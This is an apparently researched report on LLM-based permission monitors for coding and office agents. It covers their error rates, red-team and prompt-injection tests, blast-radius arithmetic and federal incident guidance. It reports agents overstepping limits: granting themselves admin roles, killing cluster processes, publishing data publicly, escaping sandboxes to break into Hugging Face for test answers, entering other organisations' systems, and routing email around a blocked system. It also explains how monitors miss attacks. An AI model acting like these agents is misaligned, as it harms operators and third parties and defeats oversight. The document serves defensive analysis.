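OpenAI's Codex runs in a sandbox, where it can read files, edit a designated folder and run local commands without review. It has to ask for approval to do anything beyond that, such as reach a website. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the monitor is a separate Codex agent that answers these requests in place of the user.

OpenAI's reviewer receives a shortened record of the session, which typically includes the user's messages, the agent's visible remarks, and relevant tool calls with their results. It doesn't receive the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up without changing anything, but it rarely does. OpenAI shows its reviewer much of what Anthropic withholds, which leaves the reviewer more exposed to planted text.

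Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, explain why OpenAI gave approval decisions to a separate agent. The main agent is trained to finish the task, which puts it under pressure to treat asking for approval as an obstacle. They illustrate the result with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use, of which 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The other 720 would have gone to the user under manual approval. Auto-review judged them instead, approving 713 and refusing 7. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

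OpenAI reports recall, the share of dangerous actions that the monitor stops, so the rest are misses. Auto-review stopped 90.3 percent of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3 percent of synthetic prompt injections that aimed to run hostile code, steal secrets or upload data. When Trębacz and colleagues added injections aimed at destructive deletion and data tampering, recall on injections fell to 90.2 percent, mainly because Auto-review rated the added cases as not serious enough, and the researchers often agreed. Recall was 96.1 percent on the hard version of MonitoringBench, a public test, but this figure counts a whole session as caught if Auto-review would refuse any action in it.

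Codex's monitor missed about 10 percent of overeager actions and Claude Code's missed 17 percent. This difference doesn't show that Codex's monitor is better, because OpenAI's test cases were synthetic, while Anthropic's were actions that agents had really attempted. On Anthropic's synthetic set, which covers data leaks, the miss rate was 5.7 percent.

OpenAI reports that Auto-review approved 99.1 percent of a sample of requests that users had already approved. Counting the other 0.9 percent as false alarms assumes that the users were right, but users who approve almost everything will have approved some requests they shouldn't have.

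When the reviewer refuses an action, Codex receives the reasons and an instruction not to seek the same outcome by another route. Trębacz and colleagues found that Codex then reached an acceptable solution in more than half of cases. Three refusals in a row, or ten among the last fifty reviews, end Codex's current turn. The user can also pick a refused action from a list and approve it for a single retry. The reviewer then checks the retry, taking the user's approval into account, and can still refuse it.

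### Requests that leave the limits unstated

The companies' own tests mostly involve recognisably dangerous actions. Outside researchers have concentrated on ordinary requests whose limits the user never spelled out, and the error rates on those requests are far higher.

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and clearing out old files, that had a clear goal but an unclear scope or risk. Of the actions that changed something outside the intended scope, 81 percent went ahead. This is partly because auto mode's monitor never judges edits inside the project folder, which made up 36.8 percent of the 253 actions that changed something. Among the 160 actions it did judge, the miss rate was still 70.3 percent and the false alarm rate 31.9 percent. Ji and colleagues say that they tested a different workload from Anthropic's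 and that their results do not contradict its 17 percent figure.

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files but doesn't say whose. The answer key allows the agent to delete only the user's own files. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the monitor approved.

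Across these tasks, the monitor in Claude Code let through 54 percent of the actions that the answer key didn't allow, the one in Qwen Code 80 percent and the one in Codex 93 percent. They also blocked between 10 and 37 percent of the actions that the key did allow. Yang and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in how often a monitor blocked the two kinds of action, which suggests that the monitors weren't reliably telling them apart.

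For 132 of the 143 actions outside the key, the rule that excluded them appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read, so the monitors arguably had no way to know the answers. Yang and colleagues therefore added a sentence to each request stating the limits, for example that the agent may delete only files that belong to a named user and project. They then had the monitors judge the same recorded actions again.

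| Monitor | Misses, original request | Misses, limits stated | False alarms, original request | False alarms, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, which adjusting a monitor's strictness cannot achieve. Stating the limits also changed what the agents tried to do. When all three agents reran the complete tasks with the added sentence, none proposed an action outside the limits.

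Stronger models did not make up for the missing sentence. Codex's monitor missed 77 of 84 actions with its usual model and 82 with a stronger one. When Yang and colleagues substituted Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code's monitor, the model refused all 197 requests for a reasoned verdict. Claude Code blocks an action when it receives no verdict, which made misses appear to fall from 10 of 24 to 1. On a separate set of 224 harmless actions, false alarms rose from 23 to 134.

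Monitors still made some errors when the limits were clear, and one kind was much more common when they couldn't see tool results. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while its owner appears in an earlier tool result. In a version of the test that ran many models through one common procedure, monitors that had the limits but not the tool results missed 60 percent of wrongful cancellations, compared with 4 percent when they had both. Anthropic hides tool results from its monitor to protect it against planted text. The experiment shows how many more wrongful cancellations a monitor can miss as a result, but not how well hiding the results protects against attacks, because nobody was attacking the monitors.

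Codex had a different weakness. Its reviewer rates how well the user has authorised an action and, separately, how risky the action is. When the limits were stated, the reviewer rated most of the forbidden actions as poorly authorised, yet it approved 16 of the 30 that it also rated as medium risk. In nearly all of those 16, it mentioned that the action was small, contained or reversible. But a user who has set limits on payments, for example, would not expect a payment outside them to be approved because it was small.

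These samples are small, and the monitors' verdicts can vary when the same actions are retested. Claude Code missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions on three occasions. Yang and colleagues also took their added sentences from the answer key, so those sentences were complete and correct, which a busy user's might not be. The clerk can still apply the result by writing "Pay this month's supplier invoices, only to the accounts in our supplier records, and ask me about anything else." This takes a few seconds longer to write and puts the printer's new account outside the request. The monitor would still need the account number from the records.

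False alarm rates also vary with the type of work, and can be much higher than Anthropic's 0.4 percent. On simulated banking and messaging tasks, Claude Code's monitor blocked about 12 percent of the authorised actions it judged, and Codex's blocked 0.7 percent. A company that wants to use a coding agent's monitor on its accounts should first measure the false alarm rate on its own payments.

### People as the alternative

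The alternative to these monitors is to ask the user for approval, but users who get too many requests tend to accept them without reading them, a problem called approval fatigue. Claude Code's approval rate was 93 percent in March and 97 percent in figures Anthropic published in August. A high rate doesn't prove that users are careless, since most requests are harmless. But according to Anthropic, the same users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code shows them before it starts work. Users evidently do object when the decision is substantial, although they may reject a plan because it is poor rather than unsafe.

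Users also find ways to stop permission prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's staff had allowed every command beginning with "python".

To compare a monitor with people directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew someone was evaluating them but not what the study was about. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer, without ever running the command. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode.

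The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6 percent. Auto mode blocked 937, or 89 percent. Anthropic's totals imply the following breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Testers tired during the sessions, refusing about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early on and about 5 percent after fifty or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

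The table also shows the effect of combining auto mode with human review, which Anthropic doesn't discuss. If the testers had reviewed everything that auto mode allowed, the two together would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, so a tired reviewer behind the monitor adds almost nothing. A reviewer who gets only a few alerts a day from the monitor might do much better, but the study didn't test that.

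The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted a database. The study included no group of careful reviewers, such as engineers responsible for a live system, so the 13.6 percent reflects people clicking through requests, not the best that people can do. Each command was clearly dangerous, whereas the overeager actions that cause most trouble look like sensible steps. Anthropic also gives no false alarm rate for the testers or the monitor, and a monitor that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. Anthropic's March figures make it unlikely that the monitor scored well by blocking indiscriminately, but the study alone doesn't rule this out.

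Even with those gaps, the difference between 14 and 89 percent is too large to attribute to the setting. It shows that auto mode is safer than approving requests out of habit, and Anthropic's finding of less serious harm in real auto mode sessions supports this. But the difference doesn't show that auto mode is safer than reading each request, and Anthropic calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for a user who approves every action carefully. It still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

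### Tests under attack

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks attacking auto mode at Anthropic's invitation. Its staff took records of real coding sessions, inserted harmful actions and checked whether the monitor stopped them. They gave a set of successful attacks to Anthropic, which then strengthened the monitor. It did this mainly by giving the monitor more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then tested the monitor again, partly on attacks Anthropic had not seen. According to Anthropic, the miss rate across all attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent.

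The improvement carried over to the unseen attacks, which are more informative because a developer can always patch the examples it has been shown. The revised monitor stopped about half of the unseen attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2 percent of those it had previously stopped. Anthropic warns that the 7 percent is not an estimate for ordinary use, since Apollo designed the attacks to find failures.

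Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) notes for developers that a monitor can step in when an agent introduces a risky change or wait until the agent runs or publishes it. Stepping in early blocks many changes that would never have hurt anyone, but waiting leaves only a few chances to act. The accounts assistant's monitor could block an edit to the printer's record or wait and block the payment that relies on it.

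Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, using 72 scenarios that Trajectory Labs wrote and kept hidden from Anthropic. It ran each scenario ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. The success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review was 5.83 percent.

Those results are weaker evidence about the monitors than they seem. With all permission checks switched off, the attacks succeeded against the Claude models only 0.09 percent of the time on average, which would be two successes in 2,160 attempts. The models themselves ignored nearly all the planted instructions, so auto mode had almost no attacks left to stop. Auto-review's effect was easier to see, because 19.03 percent of the attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded without it. Anthropic acknowledges that the test measured the models more than each product's full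 set of safeguards, and that OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the results came out.

If all 720 failed attempts were independent, the result would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4 percent. But the attempts were ten runs of each of 72 scenarios, and runs of the same scenario are far from independent. Counting only the 72 scenarios raises the limit to about 4 percent. Trajectory Labs had also tuned its attacks against an older Claude model, not against auto mode. Later that August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack that got past auto mode. According to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, he paraphrased Anthropic's reply as saying that auto mode was working as designed and relies on "a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee".

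### A probable guard or a certain one

Simon Willison, a programmer who has written about prompt injection for years, objected to this kind of monitor on the day auto mode appeared. In *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), he argued that AI-based protections are non-deterministic by nature, so the same attack may fail once and succeed the next time. He preferred a sandbox, which works the same way on every run.

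Willison later conceded in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that auto mode is better than asking people to approve things all day, but he noted that it let through 11 percent of dangerous commands in Anthropic's study. He also wanted independent confirmation of the results on prompt injection. After Rehberger's report, he concluded in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026) that a sandbox is the only safe way to run an agent that might attract an attacker.

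The makers of these monitors mostly agree that they offer no guarantees. Trębacz and colleagues write that they don't expect such systems to provide deterministic guarantees, and that Auto-review trades determinism for the ability to judge a wider range of cases. Anthropic tells users that auto mode does not guarantee safety. But shortly before the August figures appeared, Willison quoted Cat Wu of Anthropic as saying in conversation that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack".

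Trębacz and colleagues' main reply is that some users tire of the sandbox's restrictions and switch to a mode with none, which leaves them without its protection. That is a good argument for making the safe setting bearable, but not for giving up the sandbox. Auto-review itself depends on one. In OpenAI's snapshot, the sandbox handled 93 percent of actions without involving the reviewer.

Willison's objection is strongest when there is an attacker. An overeager agent doesn't search for the monitor's weak points, so a miss rate measured on typical cases is a reasonable guide to how often the monitor will fail to catch it. An attacker can try many versions of a message, keep the one that works and send it to every company that uses the same product, so an average miss rate on other people's attacks is of little use in predicting whether the monitor will catch the next one.

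A sandbox alone is too coarse for payments, so in the more promising designs a model judges the action and ordinary software enforces its decision. In the current version of Claude Code, a command that needs the network can include a list of the sites it will contact. The monitor judges the command and the list together, and if it approves, the sandbox opens those sites for that command only. A payment system could work the same way, with a monitor approving a payee and an amount and the bank's software refusing any other payment.

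If the clerk tells the assistant never to pay a new account without checking, auto mode's monitor will treat that instruction as a reason to block such a payment. But the monitor reads the instruction from the conversation record each time, and the instruction can be lost if the record grows too long and the software condenses it. Anthropic advises users who need a hard guarantee to write a rule in the settings instead. Ordinary software applies that rule before the monitor is involved.

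## Why damage grows when an agent can reach a whole enterprise

A monitor's miss rate doesn't measure how much harm each missed action does. Missing one in six dangerous actions may be tolerable if the agent can only overwrite a programmer's notes, but not if it can change every supplier's bank details. The blast radius is how much damage one wrong action, or one compromised agent, can do. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), the potential harm grows with the agent's access and the stakes of its task.

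Suppose a company's agents attempt *n* dangerous actions a year, the monitor misses a share *m* of them, and each miss costs *ℓ* on average. Then

expected loss = *n* × *m* × *ℓ*

In the earlier example, the accounts assistant attempted 10 payments to fraudsters in a year and its monitor missed 20 percent of them. At £4,200 a payment, the expected loss is 10 × 0.2 × £4,200, or £8,400. Connecting the assistant to more systems may leave the miss rate *m* unchanged, but it can raise both the number of harmful attempts *n* and the loss from each missed one *ℓ*.

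### The parts of a blast radius

It makes sense to start with what the agent's credentials reach. Saul (2026), who manages the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, recommends cataloguing an AI system's roles, keys, service accounts and delegation tokens, along with the chains of trust between services. These chains are easy to overlook. For example, if the payroll system accepts instructions from the accounts system, an assistant with a login to accounts may also be able to change salaries.

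An agent's reach can also grow during a task. Anthropic has described a case inside the company in which a user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control of the account. Auto mode stopped the action. Granting the role would not have damaged anything by itself, but it would have increased the damage its holder could do afterward.

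The damage from an action also depends on whether anyone can undo it. In another of Anthropic's cases, an upload to an internal drive failed, so Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The company could have taken the page down later, but it could not have deleted any copies strangers had made by then.

Losses grow when an agent can change resources that several departments share. The company loses £4,200 if the accounts assistant makes one payment to a fraudster's account. But if the assistant enters that account number in the printer's supplier record, every department that pays the printer will use it. Three departments that each pay £4,200 a month would lose £75,600 in six months.

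Agents can repeat an action faster than anyone can react. The third action that Anthropic's monitor stopped was an attempt to kill processes across about 2,000 pods, which are small groups of programs that a computing cluster runs as units. Claude had also queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. A series of different actions can also add to the damage. In TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer at Starkey Hearing, warns that an agent can make one wrong decision and then worsen the situation with further actions based on it.

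The last part to estimate is how many agents read the same material. *Most security teams don't know how many AI agents they're running* (Columbus, 2026) describes a demonstration by the security company CrowdStrike. A coding agent received a hidden instruction to load a malicious skill (a reusable package of instructions) and send out its credentials. CrowdStrike's software blocked the theft, and a search found 12 agents that had used the same skill.

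Reach, irreversibility and sharing raise *ℓ*, while repetition and common reading raise *n*. A company can estimate all five factors without knowing how good its monitor is.

### One document, 400 readers

Suppose 400 assistants read the same poisoned document, and the monitor misses 5 percent of such documents. The expected number of affected assistants is 400 × 0.05, or 20. If each sends the attacker one payment of £4,200, the expected loss is £84,000.

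That average is the same whether or not the assistants' monitors fail together. If each monitor errs independently, the number of assistants affected has a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.05 × 0.95), about 4.4, so it will usually be between about 12 and 28. If all 400 assistants use the same monitor, and it gives the same verdict each time, there is a 95 percent chance that none are affected and the company loses nothing, and a 5 percent chance that all are affected and it loses £1.68 million. A business that could absorb a loss of £84,000 might not survive the larger one. The chance of the larger loss is above 5 percent if the attacker has tested the document beforehand.

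Real monitors fall somewhere between these extremes. For *N* assistants, let ρ be the correlation between any two assistants' misses. The variance of the number affected is

*N* *m*(1 − *m*)[1 + (*N* − 1)ρ]

With 400 assistants and a miss rate of 5 percent, a correlation of only 0.1 between misses raises the standard deviation of the number of misses from 4.4 to about 28. Yang and colleagues found that Claude Code's monitor didn't always give the same verdict when they retested it on the same actions. But copies of a model share its blind spots, so a company that uses one product everywhere shouldn't assume that misses are independent.

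If each of the 400 assistants had an independent monitor, about 380 of the monitors would flag the document, and one attentive employee could warn everybody else. If all 400 share one monitor and it misses the document, every assistant is affected and nobody gets an alarm. A second monitor helps only if it can catch what the first one misses.

### Serious harm in real sessions

Anthropic has tried to measure how bad the harm is, as well as how often the monitor errs. Its severity scale runs from 0 to 10 and combines reach and reversibility. Overwriting a scratch file, which is fully reversible and affects only the user's own workspace, scores 0. Deleting rows from a production database, which a live service depends on, scores 7. Irreversible, company-wide harm, such as leaking all of a company's source code, scores 10.

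In a study of sessions from May and June 2026, Anthropic compared auto mode with manual approval on this scale. It used only sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded each session for severity and, separately, for how explicitly the user had requested the action, because some users do want a database wiped. Harm of severity 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level.

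Serious harm is presumably much rarer among all sessions than among flagged ones. Looking only at flagged sessions could also distort the comparison between manual and auto mode. Suppose each mode had the same number of sessions, and 63 in each contained serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3 and 2.4 percent, although the two modes were equally safe. Anthropic gives only the percentages, so readers can't check how often each kind of session was flagged. Users also chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may do different work. The result agrees with Anthropic's study of paid testers, but on its own it can't establish that auto mode caused the difference.

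### Damage outside the company

Two disclosures in July 2026 involved agents that damaged or entered systems their operators didn't own. TechTarget recounts that in the OpenAI incident mentioned earlier, two models working on a cybersecurity test exploited an unknown vulnerability to leave their sandbox, then broke into Hugging Face to get the answers. Nine days later, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' production systems. One had gone undetected for months, a delay that gives an agent, or anyone who follows it in, time to do more damage.

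Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that many researchers at the leading AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred over the summer.

These incidents came from tests of the most capable models, often on hacking tasks. Alspach (2026), in *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams*, notes that they may not apply broadly to businesses that don't run such tests. An accounts assistant is unlikely to search for unknown software flaws while paying invoices. But several of the escapes began with ordinary faults, such as a configuration error or an unintended internet connection, and most companies have similar openings.

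A company also may not know which agents it has. In August 2026, one of CrowdStrike's large corporate customers turned on a tool that searches for agents and found 18,000 on its computers, of which it had approved 300. Columbus reports that CrowdStrike would not say how many of the other 17,700 were "shadow AI", meaning tools that staff use without the IT department's knowledge. CrowdStrike presented the count at its own conference to introduce a product, so it had a reason to choose a dramatic case.

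Improving a monitor can do little good if the company doesn't know about most of its agents. If each of the 18,000 agents attempted one dangerous action a year, and the company's monitor covered only the 300 approved agents and missed 17 percent of their attempts, it would miss 51 attempts by approved agents and all 17,700 by the others. A perfect monitor for the approved agents would eliminate only the 51. The real difference was probably smaller, because the 18,000 included products such as Claude Code and Codex, which can come with their own monitors. But the company couldn't have set trust boundaries or limits for agents it didn't know about.

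### Whose permission counts

When a request affects other people, the user's permission isn't enough. A programmer who tells an agent to kill every process on a shared cluster has authorised that action, but it would also stop colleagues' work. Let *A* again be the set of actions that the user's request authorises, and let *B* be the set that the organisation allows this user's agents to take. The monitor then has to check that each action is in both sets.

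To specify *B*, an organisation needs a trust boundary, the line between the systems and people it treats as its own and everything outside. Claude Code starts with a very narrow one. According to Anthropic's documentation, the monitor trusts only the folder the agent is working in and the servers already linked to that project's code. It treats any other destination, including the company's own cloud storage, as a place where data could leak until someone adds it to a list of trusted destinations.

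Companies write the entries in ordinary prose, and Anthropic advises them to describe their systems as they would to a new engineer. Each entry prevents some false alarms but also removes a reason to block an action. If a company lists its entire internal network as trusted, the monitor is less likely to block an agent that copies salary data to a folder all staff can open. Companies can also name the places that hold sensitive data and the people who may receive it. Until a company names its critical systems, the monitor makes a rough guess, for example by treating any machine with "prod" in its name as sensitive.

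An organisation can add rules of several strengths, which differ in who can override them.

| Rule | Can a written exception override it? | Can the user override it? | What applies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny rule in the organisation's managed settings | No | No | Ordinary software, before the monitor |
| Hard deny | No | No, while auto mode is on | The monitor |
| Soft deny | Yes | Yes, by describing the exact action | The monitor |

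The weakness is in the bottom row. Claude Code combines the organisation's rules with each developer's own. A developer can't delete the organisation's entries but can add exceptions, and an exception overrides a soft deny regardless of who wrote either one. If the finance department wrote a soft deny against paying accounts that aren't in the supplier records, and the clerk added an exception for "account changes that suppliers send by email", the monitor could allow the £4,200 payment, even though neither person would have intended to approve a fraud. Anthropic warns that this combination is "not a hard policy boundary" and directs organisations to managed deny rules for actions that must never happen.

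Claude Code prevents one kind of unwanted exception by ignoring monitor settings stored in a project's own folder. Otherwise, anyone who could change the shared code could give every agent working on it new permissions.

Organisations can also weaken the rules by accident. If they write their own list of hard denies and leave out the marker that stands for the defaults, their list replaces the built-in one, including the rule against sending data outside. Companies can distribute these settings centrally, so one mistake could reach every agent at once, like the poisoned document.

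For the accounts department, the choice depends on who should be able to approve a new account. If the clerk may do so after phoning the supplier, a soft deny is suitable, because the clerk can lift it for a particular payment. If two people must always confirm a change, one clerk's instruction should not be enough, and the payment software itself should require both confirmations.

### What limits do that monitors cannot

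Narrower credentials limit the loss. Suppose the company's bank lets the 400 assistants send a combined maximum of £50,000 a day to accounts the company has never paid before. If all of them act on the poisoned document on the same day, the bank sends £50,000 and holds the rest. If someone investigates before the limit resets, the worst loss with the shared monitor falls from £1.68 million to £50,000, and the expected loss falls from £84,000 to £2,500 (5 percent of £50,000). Reaching the limit also serves as an alarm that doesn't depend on the failed monitor.

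The limit has to apply to the assistants' combined payments, because a limit of £5,000 for each assistant would let all 400 payments of £4,200 through.

A monitor can distinguish between actions that a limit treats alike. The bank's limit allows the first £50,000 to go to anyone, whether a new cleaning firm or a fraudster. A monitor that compares each account number with the supplier's record can stop the payment to the fraudster and allow the one to the cleaning firm, so the company can set the limit high enough for ordinary work.

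Narrower credentials also protect against harm that never appears in the agent's actions. In a second CrowdStrike demonstration that Columbus describes, a plugin stole credentials while the agent used it, without anyone manipulating the model. A monitor that compared the request with the agent's calls would have found little to flag. If the stolen credentials open only one system, the thief can't use them to reach the others.

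CJ Moses, Amazon's chief information security officer, said at the same event that an agent's scope should never exceed that of the person operating it. That maximum is sensible, but it can give an agent more access than it needs, because people collect access over years in a job. A clerk who also handles payroll doesn't need to give payroll access to an assistant that pays invoices. CrowdStrike's president, Michael Sentonas, said that most agents have more privileges than they should, and that too many inherit a person's permissions. He was selling a product to fix this, but a survey of 116 enterprises by VentureBeat, the publication Columbus writes for, also found few strong limits, with only 18 percent isolating their highest-risk agents.

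Sandboxes are less reliable than their reputation suggests, as the OpenAI escape showed. Moses considers containers, a common way to isolate programs from each other, an inadequate security boundary for an agent. This is a reason to put a monitor outside the sandbox as well as a model inside the approval process. If the sandbox is supposed to have no internet access, any outside connection in the network log is evidence of a failure, and a monitor can recognise it without interpreting the user's request.

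A company should first remove access that the task doesn't need, which lowers the worst-case loss with little inconvenience to the user. It should then put joint limits on the dangerous actions that remain, and use the monitor to judge individual actions within those limits. Better monitoring can't replace the first two steps when the same monitoring mistakes affect all 400 agents. For an agent confined to one person's scratch files, though, the limits may be enough.

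### What federal guidance asks of monitoring

The summer's escapes led NIST (the US national standards institute), the NSA (an intelligence agency) and CISA (the government's cybersecurity agency) to publish *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* in October 2026. The guidance sets out ten voluntary practices for preventing, detecting and recovering from incidents in which agents act without authorisation. The agencies call AI "super intelligence", the term the federal government now prefers.

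They wrote mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but say the practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. NSA (2026) goes further in its announcement and strongly encourages all organisations that use these systems to adopt the practices.

The guidance covers "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Its examples include unauthorised financial transactions. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. An overeager assistant that sends money to an account it found in old correspondence could therefore cause a control incident, but an assistant that follows a fraudster's planted instruction would not, even if the company lost the same £4,200. To tell these cases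 apart, whoever classifies the incident needs a record of what the agent read.

Two of the ten practices concern monitoring directly. One is to monitor for unexpected activity, and the other is to validate and secure the monitors themselves. Several more determine what a monitor has to work with. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that organisations:

- give agents clear instructions about the scope and limits of the task, which also gives a monitor something definite to compare actions with;
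- restrict network access to a fixed list of destinations where possible, and send any necessary traffic through a monitored gateway;
- decide in advance how to respond to particular situations, and build the means to enforce those responses automatically;
- prepare ways to block, contain or shut down an agent quickly after an incident or a near miss;
- provide a channel through which outsiders can report an incident.

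The last of these helps when an agent has entered someone else's systems and its own operator hasn't noticed. The agencies also tell organisations to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations often, so a control is inadequate if it works only when nobody looks for gaps in it.

According to Johnson, the agencies caution against relying on AI systems alone to watch and restrain other AI systems. They want people as well as AI to test the controls before use, and they encourage companies to work with independent auditors. They also want executives, once they know the risks, to help decide whether to pause or restart a project.

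Chris Painter, president of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, told Congress in October that leading companies rely almost entirely on AI to monitor their models in test environments, because there is too much data for people to examine. AI isn't the only alternative to human review, though. Ordinary software can count payments, compare destinations with a list and cut off a connection as fast as the agent acts, and it won't share a language model's blind spots.

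Stopping an agent can also do harm, especially if other systems depend on it. Saul recommends that companies work out beforehand what they can isolate without breaking production, and how much harm doing nothing would cause. The clerk could stop the accounts assistant from making new payments but still let it read invoices. Shutting down the whole accounts system would stop the fraud but might also delay everyone's salaries.

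It is less clear who should do this work when the model, the software and the request come from different people. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin on a meeting of more than 400 participants, lists areas for future work that include monitoring, collecting evidence, and dividing responsibility among those who develop, deploy and use a model.

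## Monitoring agents that do office work

Most published error rates for monitors come from coding agents, whereas the accounts assistant is an office agent, which works in email, documents, calendars and business systems. The basic comparison still applies to office work, because the monitor has to determine whether a request authorises an action, and dangerous actions are rare enough for false alarms to outnumber true ones. However, coding is a more forgiving setting than an office in several ways.

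### What changes outside code

Claude Code's monitor skips edits inside the project folder because the user can review and undo them. An agent doing office work can likewise draft a reply, or edit a document that keeps its earlier versions, without a monitor checking every step. But nobody can take back an email that a supplier has read, so the monitor has to check it before the agent sends it. A monitor that reads sessions afterwards, as OpenAI's does, can only help deal with the consequences.

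Office requests also give a monitor less to compare the agent's actions with. A programmer usually asks for a change to a particular program, and tests can show whether it works, but there is no such test for a request like "Deal with the supplier emails". Anthropic's *Claude Cowork and chat come together for Enterprise* (2026) describes a product in which the same conversation can include a quick question and a whole project. The work runs in the cloud and continues after the user closes the laptop, so the user may be away when the monitor needs an answer.

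Sometimes an agent starts work without a request. Microsoft (2026) describes a hypothetical finance agent that acts whenever an email reaches the company's invoice address, recording the payment details and sending a confirmation. An outsider's email both starts the task and supplies its material, so a monitor can compare the agent's actions only with its standing instructions, which limit it to invoice data and basic finance questions. Those instructions at least cover a narrower range of tasks than the requests a clerk might make over a year, and someone can write them carefully in advance.

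An agent that handles an accounts inbox reads mostly outsiders' writing, whereas much of what a coding agent reads is the company's own code, along with web pages and other people's software. Mail software records an apparent sender for every message, which gives a monitor a starting point for tracing where text came from. Internal documents can be unsafe too. In another of Microsoft's scenarios, an employee plants instructions in a shared document, and the agent fetches a file that the employee has no permission to open and tries to email it out.

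A company can often let a coding agent work without a network connection. An office agent reads and sends email through the same account, so cutting the connection also stops its work. The company could let the agent read email without letting it send any, but an agent that answers suppliers needs to do both.

The Hacker News' *Radio With No Radar* (2026) describes a case that combines several of these difficulties. An employee asked an assistant to start a mass email, and the company's system rejected it for having too many recipients. The assistant offered to send it from the employee's personal mailbox instead. The employee agreed without noticing that this bypassed the approved system, and an unknown number of outsiders received the email.

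The assistant's mistake resembles that of a coding agent that skips a failed check, but the assistant asked the user first, so a monitor that looked for the user's consent would have found that consent. The remedy was a fixed rule that blocks any attempt to reach more than fifty outside domains and shows the user an explanation of what the assistant is about to do. The rule is part of the definition of *B*, the set of actions that the organisation allows, because the user, an employee, had no authority to waive the limit on recipients.

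### Who may receive the information

Permission to send an email doesn't determine what the email may contain. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that privacy depends on whether a flow of information fits the setting it came from, not simply on whether the information is secret. The later form of her theory describes a flow by five features: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared.

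The accounts assistant can send the printer's account number to the company's bank to pay the printer. If a rival printing firm emails to ask for the same number, the assistant should refuse, even if the clerk has told it to answer suppliers' questions. The information and its subject are the same in both cases, but the recipient and purpose differ.

Let F(*a*) be the flows of information that an action would cause, and let *N* be the flows that the norms of the setting allow. The monitor then has two conditions to check:

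*a* ∈ *A* ∩ *B* and F(*a*) ⊆ *N*

The first condition covers what the user and the organisation permit. The second protects people who may not be in the conversation, such as the supplier or an employee whose salary is in a spreadsheet.

Microsoft gives the example of a hidden prompt that causes a human resources chatbot to send out confidential salaries. A filter that stopped every message containing salaries would also stop the monthly file to payroll. To separate the two, a monitor needs information about who the recipient is and why the data is being sent.

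Contextual integrity identifies the facts that matter but doesn't supply the norms. Few companies write down who may learn what, and an email address often doesn't reveal its owner's role. A company can write rules for the clear cases, such as that salary data goes only to payroll. In other cases, a monitor has to guess what people in the office would consider normal, and will sometimes be wrong.

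### The invoice as an office task

An experienced bookkeeper who received the printer's email would check several records before paying. A monitor would need the information in those records too, and most of it won't be in the agent's context unless someone adds it.

| Fact | Where it is | What it would settle |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase order | Purchasing system | Whether the company ordered the work, and at what price |
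| Earlier bank details | Supplier record and past payments | Whether the account is new |
| Approval limits | Finance policy or payment software | Whether the clerk may approve £4,200, or a new account |
| True sender of the email | Mail server's technical records | Whether the message came from the printer's own email system |
| Confirmation of the change | Nowhere, until someone phones the printer | Whether the new account is the printer's |

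The assistant could open the first three, but the clerk's request doesn't tell it to. Even a complete set of records could mislead a monitor, because the one detail that matters would appear among three reassuring ones. The printer did the work, the price matches the order and £4,200 may be within the clerk's limit. If a fraudster has broken into the printer's email account, the sender will look genuine too.

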